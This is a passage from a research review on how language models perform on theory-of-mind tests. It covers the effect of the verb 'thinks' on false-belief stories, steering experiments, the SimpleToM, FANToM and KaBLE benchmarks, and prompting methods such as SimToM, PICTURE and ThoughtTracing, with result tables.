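The developers of OLMo 2 released copies of the model saved at many points during training, so researchers can see when the effect appears. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter version scored over 80% on a grammar test within its first 25 billion tokens, but needed at least 300 billion to stay above chance on the belief stories. The crossover between the two wordings also developed during the main stage of training, before the model was taught to follow instructions.

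In the 13-billion-parameter version, Rivière and colleagues saw the effect of the wording appear late. Accuracy suddenly fell on true-belief stories with "thinks" and, at about the same time, rose on false-belief stories with an action verb. A simpler explanation for both changes is that the model became more inclined to name the original place, rather than getting worse at following what characters know in the first kind of story and better at it in the second.

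Kouwenhoven and colleagues also compared basic models with versions that had further training. Training to follow instructions narrowed the gap between the two wordings on false-belief stories by an estimated 0.37 in log-odds, though the interval runs from 0.02 to 0.72. Training for reasoning widened the gap by 1.09 and lowered performance on true-belief stories. The researchers conclude that reasoning training specialises models for false-belief questions that contain "thinks" and makes them worse at the others.

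That conclusion needs some caution because the reasoning versions came from only two model families, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3. They were also scored without the written reasoning they had been trained to produce, so the result describes only how this training affects an immediate answer.

### Steering with a "think" direction

To test whether the wording itself was responsible, Kouwenhoven and colleagues changed the activations of the instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. They took pairs of stories that differed only in their last sentence, one with "thinks" and one with an action verb, and recorded the activations at the last token of each. They subtracted one set from the other to get a direction representing the difference in wording. They then steered the model by adding this direction to its activations or subtracting it. For each scenario, they built the direction from the other 11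 so that it could not carry over details of the story being tested.

The effects were clearest in layers 10 to 12. Adding the direction to stories with an action verb made the model behave more as if it had read "thinks", raising accuracy on false-belief stories and lowering it on true-belief ones. Subtracting the direction from stories with "thinks" had the opposite effect on both. Contrary to this pattern, adding the direction to false-belief stories that already contained "thinks" lowered accuracy, perhaps because too large a change disrupts the model.

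The experiment shows that a difference in how the model represents the two wordings can change its answers. It does not isolate the meaning of "thinks", because the endings also differ in their prepositions ("in the" versus "from the") and in whether they describe a state of mind or an action. A direction built from two action verbs would show how much of the effect comes from these other differences.

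### Why "thinks" may suggest a mistake

The proposed explanation comes from linguistics. "Alex knows that Bo went to the store" takes it for granted that Bo went. A speaker who is sure that Bo went would usually say "knows", so choosing "thinks" suggests that the speaker is unsure or believes Alex is wrong. Linguists call this suggestion an anti-presupposition. In a belief story, the narrator has just said where the object is, so "thinks" is more naturally read as a sign that the character is mistaken than that the narrator is unsure. A model could learn from its training text that "thinks" often comes with a mistaken belief, without working out what any particular character saw.

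People show a bias in the same direction. In the human data from Trott and colleagues, the odds of naming the original place were nearly three times as high with "thinks" as with "goes to get". *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* places people at the 49th percentile of the 41 models for the size of this effect. But what the character saw affected people's answers more than any model's. The researchers infer that exposure to language could explain people's response to the verb, but not all of their response to what the character knows.

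The wording "goes to get" may introduce its own bias. "Sean goes to get the book from the basket" suggests that the book is in the basket, which could explain why the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 almost never named the original place with that wording. "Sean looks for the book in the..." would be a better comparison, because people often look in the wrong place. Testers should also try other verbs of belief. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, found large differences between verbs when models had to confirm beliefs that users had stated about themselves.

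A control by Rivière and colleagues gives the clearest evidence that the word "thinks" can push a model towards an answer the story rules out. They kept the stories but asked about the character who had moved the object. In one, Marta moves David's wine from the garage to the fridge, and the last sentence becomes "Marta thinks the wine is in the...". The answer should be the fridge, because she put the wine there herself. On questions like this, OLMo 2 13B still favoured the original place. Using "thinks" multiplied the odds of that answer by about nine. The odds were also about two and a half times as high when David had missed the move, although the question was not about him. The model seems to have represented that someone's belief was out of date without linking that belief to the right person.

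The verb may also have contributed to GPT-3.5's failures on Ullman's altered stories. In most of those stories the character's belief was true, and the prompts behind the figures quoted earlier ended with "believes" or "thinks".

### What a pass on false belief proves

The word "thinks" itself favours the original place, so a correct false-belief answer to a "thinks" question is weak evidence that a model followed what the character knew. OLMo 2 13B's answers to these questions barely differed between stories where the character missed the move and stories where the character didn't.

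The published accuracies imply that, with "thinks", OLMo 2 13B got both the false-belief story and its control right in 13% to 19% of pairs, which is worse than random guessing. With "goes to get", it got both right in 44% to 54% of pairs, even though its score on the false-belief stories alone was lower.

A correct false-belief answer with an action verb is better evidence, since that wording tends to make models favour the object's current place, but it still isn't enough without the control. The safest approach is to use both wordings with both versions of each story and give credit only when all four answers are right. Random guessing would then succeed one time in 16. Studies should also report the log-odds, because a model can fail this strict test and still respond consistently to what characters see.

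That is one reason not to conclude that these models lack perspective-taking. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, the 14 models passed a test that accounted for the effect of the verb. Kouwenhoven and colleagues say the crossover does not rule out genuine reasoning about beliefs, since a learned association with "thinks" could interfere with such reasoning. But they add that a model should be credited with the ability only if it does equally well on true and false beliefs. People don't fully meet that standard on these stories either.

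For comparison, many children who have learned to pass false-belief tasks at about age four then begin to fail true-belief ones, and recover only at about eight to ten. One explanation is that they use a simple rule, such as expecting anyone who cannot see an object to look in the wrong place. Another is that they suspect a trick because the answer is so obvious, since people rarely ask what someone believes unless that person could be mistaken. Schidelko and Rakoczy (2025), in *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?*, tested these explanations on 165 children aged four to seven. The children passed both kinds of task when the tasks were modified, even in conditions where the simple rule predicted failure.

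So a child who fails a true-belief control may still be able to reason about beliefs. The same may be true of a model, but nobody has run the equivalent test. It could follow an earlier experiment in which children did much better on the true-belief question when the same story included a second character who was mistaken, which gave a reason for asking the question. If a model also improved on such stories, its earlier failures would look more like a misreading of the question. If it gave the mistaken character's answer for both characters, as OLMo 2 13B tended to do with Marta, its problem would be keeping track of who believes what.

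## Testing belief without a story that says who saw what

The stories about Mira and Sean each include a sentence that makes clear what the character could know, such as that Mira was watching a robin or that Sean missed the move. In ordinary life nobody supplies this information. Nobody points out that a shopper can't see into a sealed can, and people with a mistaken belief don't say that it is mistaken.

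Researchers have tested whether models can track beliefs in four ways that don't involve stating who saw what. Some tests use scenes in which the reader has to infer what a character could see, and others use conversations that people leave and rejoin. A third kind drops the story and gives the model a bare statement such as "I believe that p". In a fourth kind, the model has to take a person's belief into account to succeed, but is not asked what that belief is. Models that answer direct questions about belief well often do badly on these tests.

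### Scenes that never mention seeing

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The researchers kept out words such as "sees" and "notices", so a model has to infer that a shopper cannot see inside the can. Other stories involve a second-hand fridge with a hidden fault, a locked phone, or an exam in which somebody cheated on another floor.

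Each story comes with three questions. Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? Will she pay for the chips or report the mould? Given that she paid, was that reasonable? The right answers are that she isn't aware, that she will pay, and that paying was reasonable. The last two answers depend on the first.

The researchers tested 21 models, adding newer ones such as GPT-5 in a revised version of the study. The table shows the percentage of right answers for eight of them. Each question has two options, so guessing would score 50%.

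| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5 | 7.6 | 29.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1 | 98.6 | 58.8 | 32.5 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

Ten of the 21 models scored above 95% on the awareness question, but none came close to that on the other two. GPT-5 almost always answered that the character did not know about the problem, yet in more than a third of the stories it predicted that she would act as if she did. It called her behaviour unreasonable in 60% of the stories.

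A model that was guessing would score near 50%. Llama 3.1 405B gave the wrong judgment 90% of the time, so it was applying some consistent rule. Most likely, it judged the act by the facts in the story instead of by what the character knew. Several small models scored higher on this question only because they were close to guessing.

The word "reasonable" is awkward here because buying mouldy chips is a bad outcome whatever the buyer knew. The researchers tried other wordings on three of the larger models, including asking whether it was wrong of Mary to pay, but none of the models scored above 30% with any wording. People who answered the questions for 50 of the stories were much more consistent across the three types, so the wording doesn't seem to mislead human readers in the same way.

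The awareness scores are harder to interpret because the character is unaware in every story, so a model that always answers "no" gets full marks. Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest models in the study, scored 91.8% on awareness, while the larger Llama 3.2 3B scored 62.1%. A habit of answering "no" would explain that gap better than a better understanding of what the characters can see. Gu and colleagues left out true-belief stories because a model could answer them correctly from the facts alone, but pairing each story with a true-belief version and scoring the two together avoids that problem. For example, in the second version a shop assistant could tell Mary about the mould before she reaches the till, which would reverse the answers to all three questions.

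So the gap between the first column and the others may exist partly because the first question is easy. The other columns' scores would still be low, though, and a true-belief control could make them look worse. A model that predicts everyone will act on the facts would be right about Mary once the assistant had told her, without taking her perspective in either version.

### What reminders and prompts change

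The researchers also tried to help three of the models. Each cell in the table below gives the percentage of correct answers about what the character will do, then the percentage about whether that action was reasonable.

| Help given | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5 / 15.3 | 58.2 / 10.0 | 67.0 / 24.9 |
| A standing instruction to consider everyone's mental state | 47.3 / 14.9 | 64.5 / 9.9 | 68.9 / 27.1 |
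| "Think step by step" | 62.8 / 39.2 | 57.2 / 35.2 | 77.2 / 39.4 |
| A reminder of the model's own answer about awareness | 82.8 / 42.2 | 89.5 / 25.8 | 96.9 / 84.1 |

Giving the models general advice did little. Asking them to reason step by step helped more, but a model can write long reasoning that leaves out what the character knows. In one story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o reasoned that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control because the toolbox contained a dangerous snake. Its written steps didn't mention how the neighbour could have found out about the snake.

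The reminder put the awareness question and the model's own answer into the prompt before the new question. It nearly closed the gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For the other two models, it greatly improved predictions of behaviour but left judgments below chance. Adding an instruction to think about what each person is aware of brought all three above 90% on both questions. The models can therefore answer questions about these stories, and their usual failures do not come from a lack of knowledge about cans or toolboxes.

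Gu and colleagues didn't try these aids on GPT-5 or the other reasoning models, which already write out reasoning before they answer. Raising o1's reasoning effort to high changed its scores by less than two points. GPT-5 is a 2025 model, and later models may not show the gap seen in its row.

### Conversations that people leave and rejoin

A written story is a summary, and its writer tends to include the facts that matter. Conversation contains fewer such hints. For *FANToM*, Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023) had an early OpenAI model write 256 conversations in which people come and go. In one, Kailey goes to get a coffee, and while she is away Linda tells David and Sally that her dog is a golden retriever. Kailey then returns and asks what they are discussing. The text shows when she left and came back, but nobody mentions what she missed.

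The researchers asked about the same piece of information in six ways:

- what breed Kailey would think the dog is, with a free answer
- the same question, with two options
- which characters could answer the question "What is the breed of Linda's dog?"
- whether each character in turn could answer it
- which characters know that the dog is a golden retriever
- whether each character in turn knows this

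All six questions depend on who was present when Linda spoke. A model that has worked out who was there should get them all right, while one that relies on the wording of a particular question will probably get at least one wrong. The lists also serve as a control, because some characters know the answer and a model that treats everyone as ignorant will fail. To catch models that match words, the researchers wrote wrong answers to the belief questions that share more words with the conversation than the right answers do.

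The main comparison counted a success only when every question about a piece of information was answered correctly, excluding the free-form answer. People succeeded 87.5% of the time. GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning succeeded 26.6% of the time in June 2023, and the other models without special training scored below 4%. The same version of GPT-4 scored 14.8% when retested in October, which is a good reason to record the date of a test as well as the model's name.

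This comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. The human volunteers, all graduate students, did not have to answer the yes-or-no questions, because the lists had already covered them. Strict scoring also means that occasional errors lower scores sharply, as in Kosinski's tasks. But GPT-4 was inconsistent on a simpler measure too. Without step-by-step reasoning, its answers about whether a given character knew the information agreed across question types for only 66.8% of characters.

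Models chose the right belief from two options more often than they correctly listed who knew the information, although the first task seems to depend on the second. Some models that were better at stating the breed were worse at saying what Kailey would think, because they attributed to her the answer she had missed. When asked to reason step by step, the models less often credited absent characters with knowledge, but most of them more often left out characters who had been present. Part of the apparent improvement may therefore have been a greater readiness to call people ignorant, which a test that asked only about Kailey would have counted as progress.

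These scores describe 2023 models. *TactfulToM* (Liu, Pretty and colleagues, 2025) is a more recent test with the same basic design. It uses 100 conversations that contain a white lie, such as inventing a reservation to get out of an invitation. Some characters know both the truth and the reason for the lie, some know only the truth, and the target hears only the lie. All of the models, including o1 and DeepSeek R1, did substantially worse than people, and the reasoning models did not consistently beat ordinary ones. Liu and colleagues concluded that models could keep track of what the characters knew but often failed to use it to explain why somebody had lied. This resembles the gap in SimpleToM, though here some characters do know the truth.

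### A belief with no story

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tests belief without describing any events. In one task from its KaBLE test, a user writes "I believe that p" and then asks "Do I believe that p?", where p is either a well-established fact or a clear falsehood. The options are yes, no and undeterminable. The right answer is always yes, because the user has just stated that belief.

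James Zou, one of the researchers, describes a less formal case in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). He tells ChatGPT that he believes humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction he believes they use. ChatGPT asks for more context and explains that the idea is a myth, instead of answering "10%".

The published version of the study, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), covers 24 models. GPT-4o confirmed that the user believed p 98.2% of the time when p was true, but only 64.4% of the time when p was false. DeepSeek R1 fell from over 90% to 14.4%. The models did much better when the false belief was somebody else's, as in "James believes that p". Newer models averaged 95% on these questions and 62.6% on false beliefs that the user held, while older models averaged 79% and 52.5%.

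The most useful result here is that models do much better on questions about James's beliefs than on questions about the user's. Both require the model to separate what someone believes from what is true, so a general inability to do that cannot explain the difference. More likely, "I believe" leads a model to correct the user, which developers generally want it to do.

Nguyen and Salim tested that explanation on ten open models and 18 ways of expressing a belief. With "I believe", the models were 28 percentage points more accurate on true claims than on false ones. The gap grew to 50 points with "I vaguely remember". With "I seriously doubt", the models were 14 points more accurate on false claims. A tendency to correct users would explain this reversal, because a user who doubts a false claim is right and needs no correction.

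They then had another model sort a sample of the written reasoning. In about 43% of the sample, the model being tested mainly checked whether the claim was true. On false claims, those answers were right 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the rest. This is only a correlation, so they also tested the models with added instructions. The table shows accuracy on false claims, averaged over the ten models and the phrases "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain".

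| Instruction about checking the claim | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model must check it | 37.2% |
| No instruction | 48.3% |
| The model may check it | 56.8% |
| The model must not check it | 80.7% |

The instruction not to check adds no information about the user, but it removes most of the errors. Nguyen and Salim conclude that the models already had the ability but were answering the wrong question, which was whether p is true.

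The belief is already in the prompt, so a model can pass by repeating what the user wrote, and about 17% of the sampled reasoning did little more than that. The right answer is yes in every case, and the study didn't include reversed questions such as "I believe that p. Do I not believe that p?" A pass on KaBLE is therefore weak evidence of perspective-taking. A failure shows something narrower but still useful, that a model can answer from the facts even when the prompt states what the person believes.

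A model's score on one of these tests predicts little about its score on another. DeepSeek R1, for example, was the best of the 21 models at judging behaviour in SimpleToM but did very badly on users' false beliefs in KaBLE.

### Tasks that depend on a belief

People usually take someone else's perspective for a reason, such as deciding what to say or do next. In *Theory of Mind Benchmarks Are Broken for Large Language Models*, Riemer and colleagues (2024) distinguish literal theory of mind, predicting what another agent will do, from functional theory of mind, adapting to that agent. If an opponent at rock-paper-scissors always plays rock, a model that predicts "rock" has literal theory of mind, but it has functional theory of mind only if it then plays paper. They found that many open models predicted their partners well but adapted poorly, even to partners who followed very simple rules.

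GPT-4.1 showed a similar gap in Sohail and colleagues' inspection game. Both results show that a model may not use a prediction it has made, but neither tests whether a model can keep track of what someone has not seen.

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore et al., 2025) uses a persuasion task instead of a story. The participant has to change another party's decision, and the right facts to mention depend on what that party already believes and wants. People did better than OpenAI's o1-preview when participants had to find out those beliefs and wants for themselves. When the researchers supplied them at the start, o1-preview did better than people. The model could evidently plan around another party's state of mind once it was described, but was worse at seeking out that information.

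Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, removed conversation from the task. They adapted ExploreToM, the program that searches for difficult belief stories, so that the model creates the events itself. In an example they gave to human participants, Olivia must end up in the cafeteria believing that the laptop is in the break room, while it is actually at reception. One solution is to bring Olivia and the laptop into the break room, send Olivia to the cafeteria, and then move the laptop to reception. The laptop has to move after Olivia leaves, because otherwise she would see it go.

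They gave 600 such tasks to six models and to people, who used a drag-and-drop display. Each task also had a question version, in which the model read a finished story that met the same goals and had to answer correctly about every part of those goals. The next table covers the 440 tasks that involved a false belief. Its percentages come from the counts Slater and colleagues report.

| Participant | Answered every question correctly | Met every goal by acting |
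|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| People | Not tested | 55% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score on the questions but one of the lower scores for acting, so choosing a model for this kind of task by its answers would have been a mistake. GPT-5's two scores did not differ significantly, and it was the only model to do better than people. The human figure excludes anyone who could not pass two easy practice tasks, but it may still understate how well people can do with more experience of the display.

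GPT-5 also succeeded and failed on different tasks in the two versions. It met the goals in 74 of the 102 tasks where it had got a question wrong. If success in the two versions were unrelated, the expected number would be about 81, so its answers were almost no help in predicting which tasks it would manage. Chance variation between runs could explain some of this. The versions also differ in that a model can choose a simple sequence of events when it acts, but has to follow the given sequence when it answers questions.

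GPT-5's scores of 80% here and 64.4% in SimpleToM don't show that acting is easier than predicting, because the tasks give different amounts of guidance. Slater and colleagues state the goal as a belief, which makes it clear from the start that what Olivia sees matters. They also give explicit rules: a character learns everything that happens in her room and nothing that happens elsewhere. In the SimpleToM story about Mary and the can, nothing in the question about what she will do suggests that her knowledge matters. A stricter test of whether a model uses information about beliefs would set a practical goal, such as getting Olivia to fetch the laptop without help, and require the model to infer that she is looking in the wrong room.

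### Whether the viewpoint is missing or unused

GPT-5 can answer that Mary is unaware of the mould and then expect her to report it. There are two possible explanations. The model may not represent what she knows as it reads the story, and may work this out only when asked about it. It would then have only the facts of the story to use when asked what she will do next. Alternatively, it may represent her ignorance as it reads but not use this when predicting what she will do.

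The result of the reminder experiment fits both explanations. The reminder may have supplied a fact the model had not represented, that Mary was ignorant, or it may have shown that a fact the model had already represented was relevant. An instruction to think about what each person knows is ambiguous in the same way, since the model could be retrieving the information or computing it for the first time.

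A missing representation can't fully explain some of the failures, because the model had the information in its prompt and did not use it. With the reminder, Llama 3.1 405B's prompt included the model's own answer about the character's awareness, which was almost always right, but the model still gave the wrong judgment in about three quarters of the stories. In KaBLE, the prompt states the user's belief explicitly. These failures make it more plausible that models also fail to use what they have worked out silently, but they don't show that the models had worked out anything about Mary.

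Evidence from inside a model could separate the two explanations. Language models like these process text from left to right, so the activations for the words of a story are the same whatever question follows it. A researcher could take pairs of SimpleToM stories, one as written and one in which somebody tells the character about the problem, and train a probe to predict from the activations at the end of each story whether the character knows about the problem. The controls should include stories in which somebody tells a different person, because otherwise the probe might only detect the extra sentence. The probe should also work on kinds of stories it was not trained on, such as stories about locked phones if it was trained on stories about food.

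The important cases are the stories where the model predicts the wrong action. If the probe still classifies the character as unaware in these stories, and steering the model along the probe's direction corrects the prediction, then the model represented the character's viewpoint but failed to use it. If the probe can detect the character's awareness only after a question mentions it, the model is probably working it out only when asked. This second result would be less conclusive, because a probe can miss information that a model stores in an unexpected form.

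The experiment could use Qwen2.5-14B instead of GPT-5, whose activations are not available to outside researchers. Qwen2.5-14B is the open model in which Sahin and colleagues traced the components behind belief answers. On SimpleToM, it scored 93.5% on awareness, 35.3% on behaviour and 15.5% on judgment.

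## Making the model reason about the character before it answers

GPT-4o became much better at predicting what Mary would do when the prompt included a reminder that she did not know about the mould. Other methods have the model work out the character's viewpoint itself before it answers. They range from adding one sentence to the prompt to running a program that sends the model many prompts for each story. Researchers disagree about whether reasoning models do better than ordinary ones on questions about belief.

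### From a plain request to a filtered story

The simplest way to help is to add a sentence such as "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, which does not mention the characters. Its effect on belief stories is unpredictable. *Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested it on ToMi, a set of Sally-style stories built from templates. GPT-4's accuracy on false-belief questions rose from 25.5% to 74.25%, while GPT-3.5's fell from 67.25% to 34%.

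Wilf and colleagues suspected that the models were trying to work out what the character knew and answer the question at the same time. Their method, SimToM, separates these tasks into two prompts. The model first receives the story, with an instruction to output only the events the character knows about. It then receives this shortened story and the question. The idea comes from simulation theory, which holds that people predict what someone else will think by imagining themselves in the other person's position.

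In one example, a woman fills a cup with whole milk, a man swaps it for oat milk while she isn't looking, and she then adds cinnamon. A model that reads the whole story will often say she believes the customer got oat milk with cinnamon, because that is what the customer got. Removing the swap, which she didn't see, leaves a story that mentions only whole milk and cinnamon. Asking the model to remove the unseen events and answer the question in a single prompt worked much less well than using separate prompts, perhaps because the full story was still in the prompt when the model answered.

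*Perceptions to Beliefs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2024) introduces PercepToM, a method that splits the work between the model and an ordinary program. The model lists who perceived each sentence of the story. The program then keeps only the sentences that the character perceived, and the model answers from those.

Jeon and Lee (2026), in *PICTURE*, keep the full story and prompt the model to think step by step about which events the character does and does not know about. They then use a second prompt to get a final answer based on that reasoning.

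### One story through SimToM and PICTURE

Jeon and Lee show what GPT-3.5 did with the same ToMi story under both methods. Liam, Jackson and Owen enter a front yard, where a radish is in a crate. Liam leaves, and Owen moves the radish to a bottle. The question is where Liam will look for the radish.

SimToM's first step should have removed only Owen's move. GPT-3.5 instead kept just the two sentences in which Liam enters and leaves, so it also removed the crate. In the second prompt, the model had to choose between the crate and the bottle after a story that didn't mention the radish, and it chose the bottle.

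With PICTURE, GPT-3.5 went through the events one at a time. It wrote that Liam knew the radish was in the crate, that he did not know what happened in the yard after he left, and that he did not know about Owen's move. It answered "crate".

Jeon and Lee also checked 50 false-belief questions by hand. With SimToM, GPT-3.5 treated an event the character had missed as known in 18% of them and a known event as missed in 30%, compared with 2% and 6% with PICTURE. Jeon and Lee blame SimToM's strict output format, since models often reason less well when they have to write in a fixed form. Mistakes in SimToM are also harder to recover from, because the deleted sentence is no longer available when the model answers.

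Besides instructions, both ToMi prompts include the rules that a character knows about everything that happens in the room she is in, and nothing that happens there after she leaves. The model therefore did not have to work out that what a character knows depends on what she sees.

### How much the prompts help

The table shows accuracy on false-belief questions from BigToM, a set of stories that GPT-4 helped write. These stories usually state whether the character noticed the change. Jeon and Lee ran all the methods.

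| Model | Unaided | Step by step | PercepToM | SimToM | PICTURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 41.1% | 56.1% | 45.7% | 70.4% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 88.6% | 90.2% | 87.5% | 91.5% | 96.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.8% | 61.8% | 67.3% | 73.9% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.3% | 73.3% | 63.0% | 74.3% | 95.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 75.8% | 80.3% | 82.8% | 67.8% | 93.1% |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are older models, and the two from 2025, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 12B, are small. PICTURE did best with all five models tested, but some of its lead may have little to do with characters, because Gemma 3 12B scored 91.0% when the prompt only asked it to make a plan and carry it out.

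Almost all of GPT-4o's improvement came from questions about what the character will do, where PICTURE raised its accuracy from 79.5% to 94.1%. On questions about what the character believes, its accuracy was already 97.8% and rose to 98.8%. Unaided, GPT-3.5 had a larger gap, scoring 69.3% on belief questions and 13.0% on action questions. SimpleToM also showed that models did worse on action questions than on belief questions.

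A prompt that asks what a character doesn't know could also make a model too likely to answer that she is ignorant. The results on true-belief stories show whether it did. The next table gives GPT-3.5's accuracy on ToMi.

| Prompt | False belief | True belief |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 64.6% | 69.8% |
| Plain question, with the rules | 71.5% | 48.3% |
| Step by step | 55.3% | 77.5% |
| Step by step, with the rules | 78.8% | 48.0% |
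| PercepToM | 79.7% | 62.7% |
| SimToM | 81.0% | 51.0% |
| PICTURE | 83.5% | 71.9% |

Adding the rules to a step-by-step prompt raised accuracy on false belief by more than 23 points and lowered it on true belief by nearly 30. SimToM scored close to this combined prompt on both tests, so a study that tested only false belief would have overstated the benefit of SimToM's filtering step. Jeon and Lee argue that the rules do not explain PICTURE's advantage. They are right when both tests are considered together, since PICTURE is the only method here that does well on false belief without doing worse than the plain question on true belief. But on false belief alone, the rules account for most of the difference between PICTURE and step-by-step prompting.

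PICTURE raised GPT-4o's scores on both kinds of ToMi story, from 80.2% to 90.5% on false belief and from 64.2% to 91.1% on true belief. On the conversations in FANToM, GPT-4o's score rose from 52.5% to 91.5% on false belief but fell from 89.0% to 79.6% on true belief.

### From what she saw to what she believes

PercepToM came out of a study of where models go wrong. To answer the question about Liam, a model has to infer that he did not see Owen move the radish, and then that he still believes it is in the crate. Jung and colleagues tested these two steps separately on eight models from 2023 and 2024.

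The models were fairly good at identifying who perceived each sentence, averaging 78.1% correct in ToMi and 92.6% in FANToM. They did about as well on false-belief stories as on true-belief ones. These averages may overstate their ability, though, because one mistake about the sentence in which the object moves is enough to make the answer wrong.

For the second step, the researchers gave the models the full story, the belief question, and a correct list of who had perceived what. The list hardly helped the models answer false-belief questions. The researchers then used the same list to remove everything the character had not perceived from the story. The table compares the two conditions on ToMi for the five models that did best at the first step.

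| Model | False belief, full story and list | False belief, filtered story | True belief, full story and list | True belief, filtered story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 38.4% | 98.7% | 97.0% | 98.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72.3% | 99.3% | 98.0% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 86.3% | 99.3% | 85.4% | 66.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 32.0% | 98.0% | 81.0% | 67.7% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 60.7% | 97.0% | 89.4% | 75.7% |

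Jung and colleagues conclude that the models struggle to ignore information the character doesn't have. In humans, psychologists call the ability to ignore such information inhibitory control, and children with more of it tend to do better on false-belief tasks.

This explanation fits the false-belief columns better than the true-belief ones. In a true-belief story the character saw nearly everything, so filtering removes little, yet four of the five models got worse. This may be because the models treat a question about where somebody will look as a sign that the person is mistaken, much as the word "thinks" suggests a mistake.

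Jeon and Lee found that how the information is expressed also matters. They kept the full story but put words such as "Liam does not know that" before each event the character had missed. Accuracy on false belief rose substantially, and accuracy on true belief did not fall. The list of perceivers had contained the same information, but a model had to find the entry without Liam's name and infer that he did not know about that event. With the added words, it did not have to make that inference. GPT-5.1 had trouble with the same link between seeing and knowing in CogToM.

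### Tracking several hypotheses

*Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) introduces ThoughtTracing, the most elaborate method. It uses a character's actions as well as her perceptions to infer what she believes, while the other methods use only her perceptions. This helps when a story describes what someone does but not what she wants or expects.

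The program first has a model separate the character's actions from the rest of the story and describe what she perceived. The model then proposes four hypotheses about what she is thinking and revises each one as the story goes on. Whenever she acts, it rates how likely that action would be under each hypothesis, choosing from six options between "very likely (around 90%)" and "very unlikely (below 10%)". If r₁ to r₄ are the four ratings, the weight of hypothesis i is

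wᵢ = rᵢ / (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄).

Suppose a man opens a kitchen cabinet, and the model rates this action as 90%, 50%, 50% and 10% likely under its four hypotheses about what he is looking for. The hypotheses then get weights of 0.45, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.05. If a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, the program tends to copy those and drop the weak ones. The model writes a summary of the weighted hypotheses at each step, and the program inserts these summaries into the story before asking the question. Statisticians use a similar procedure, sequential Monte Carlo, to track something they cannot observe directly.

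On a reworded version of ToMi, ThoughtTracing raised GPT-4o's average accuracy from 59.5% to 76.0%, while step-by-step prompting reached 67.0%. Most of ThoughtTracing's gain came from working out what the character perceived. Removing that step lowered the score by 16.2 points, while giving the hypotheses equal weights lowered it by only 4.2 points.

Weighing the hypotheses can matter more when a character's actions reveal her goals. In stories about a person searching a home for an object, Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 9 points without the weighing step and 2 without the perception step. GPT-4o still depended more on perception, losing 7 points without that step and 4 without the weighing.

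### What a gain from prompting shows

Once SimToM or PercepToM has correctly filtered Liam's story, the crate is the only location left in it for the radish. A model could then answer the question about Liam just by saying where the radish is. Any perspective-taking has to happen in the first step, where the prompt supplies the rules. PICTURE's results are more informative because both locations are still in the model's context while it works out what Liam knows.

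A gain from any of these prompts shows that a model can use the character's viewpoint when prompted, but doesn't show that it does so unprompted. If anything, a large gain suggests that it doesn't, since a model already using the viewpoint would have little room to improve.

Simply mentioning the character's mind may have some effect. Jeon and Lee replaced PICTURE's question about what the character knows with other text, then tested GPT-3.5 on false-belief questions from ToMi. It scored between 82.3% and 83.5% with six rewordings of the question, and 57.8% with a remark about the weather. It still scored 76.7% with an instruction to completely ignore what the character thinks.

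Testers should therefore report scores with and without such a prompt, on both versions of each story. They should do the same for other ways of leading a model, such as starting its reply with "Let's put ourselves in A's shoes" or training it on belief tasks with reinforcement learning.

### Reasoning models and effort

Some reasoning models have a setting for how much effort to spend. When Kim and colleagues raised OpenAI's o3-mini from low to high effort on the reworded ToMi stories, its accuracy rose from 62.5% to 99.5% on false belief but fell from 65.5% to 28.5% on true belief. The average was 64% at both settings, so the extra reasoning made the model more likely to answer that the character was mistaken, with no overall gain in accuracy. OpenAI's o1 stayed near 97% on false belief, and higher effort raised its true-belief score from 37% to 49%.

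In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary ones on three sets of questions. HiToM has stories in which several characters enter and leave a room, move an object and sometimes deceive each other. Its hardest questions are about fourth-order beliefs, that is, where one character thinks a second thinks a third thinks a fourth thinks the object is. ToMATO has conversations between role-playing models, with questions about beliefs, feelings and intentions up to the second order. The third set is *ToMBench*. Each cell below gives the ordinary model's accuracy, then the reasoning model's.

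| Models | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o3 | 60.7% / 74.7% | 82.2% / 81.7% | 79.7% / 81.8% |
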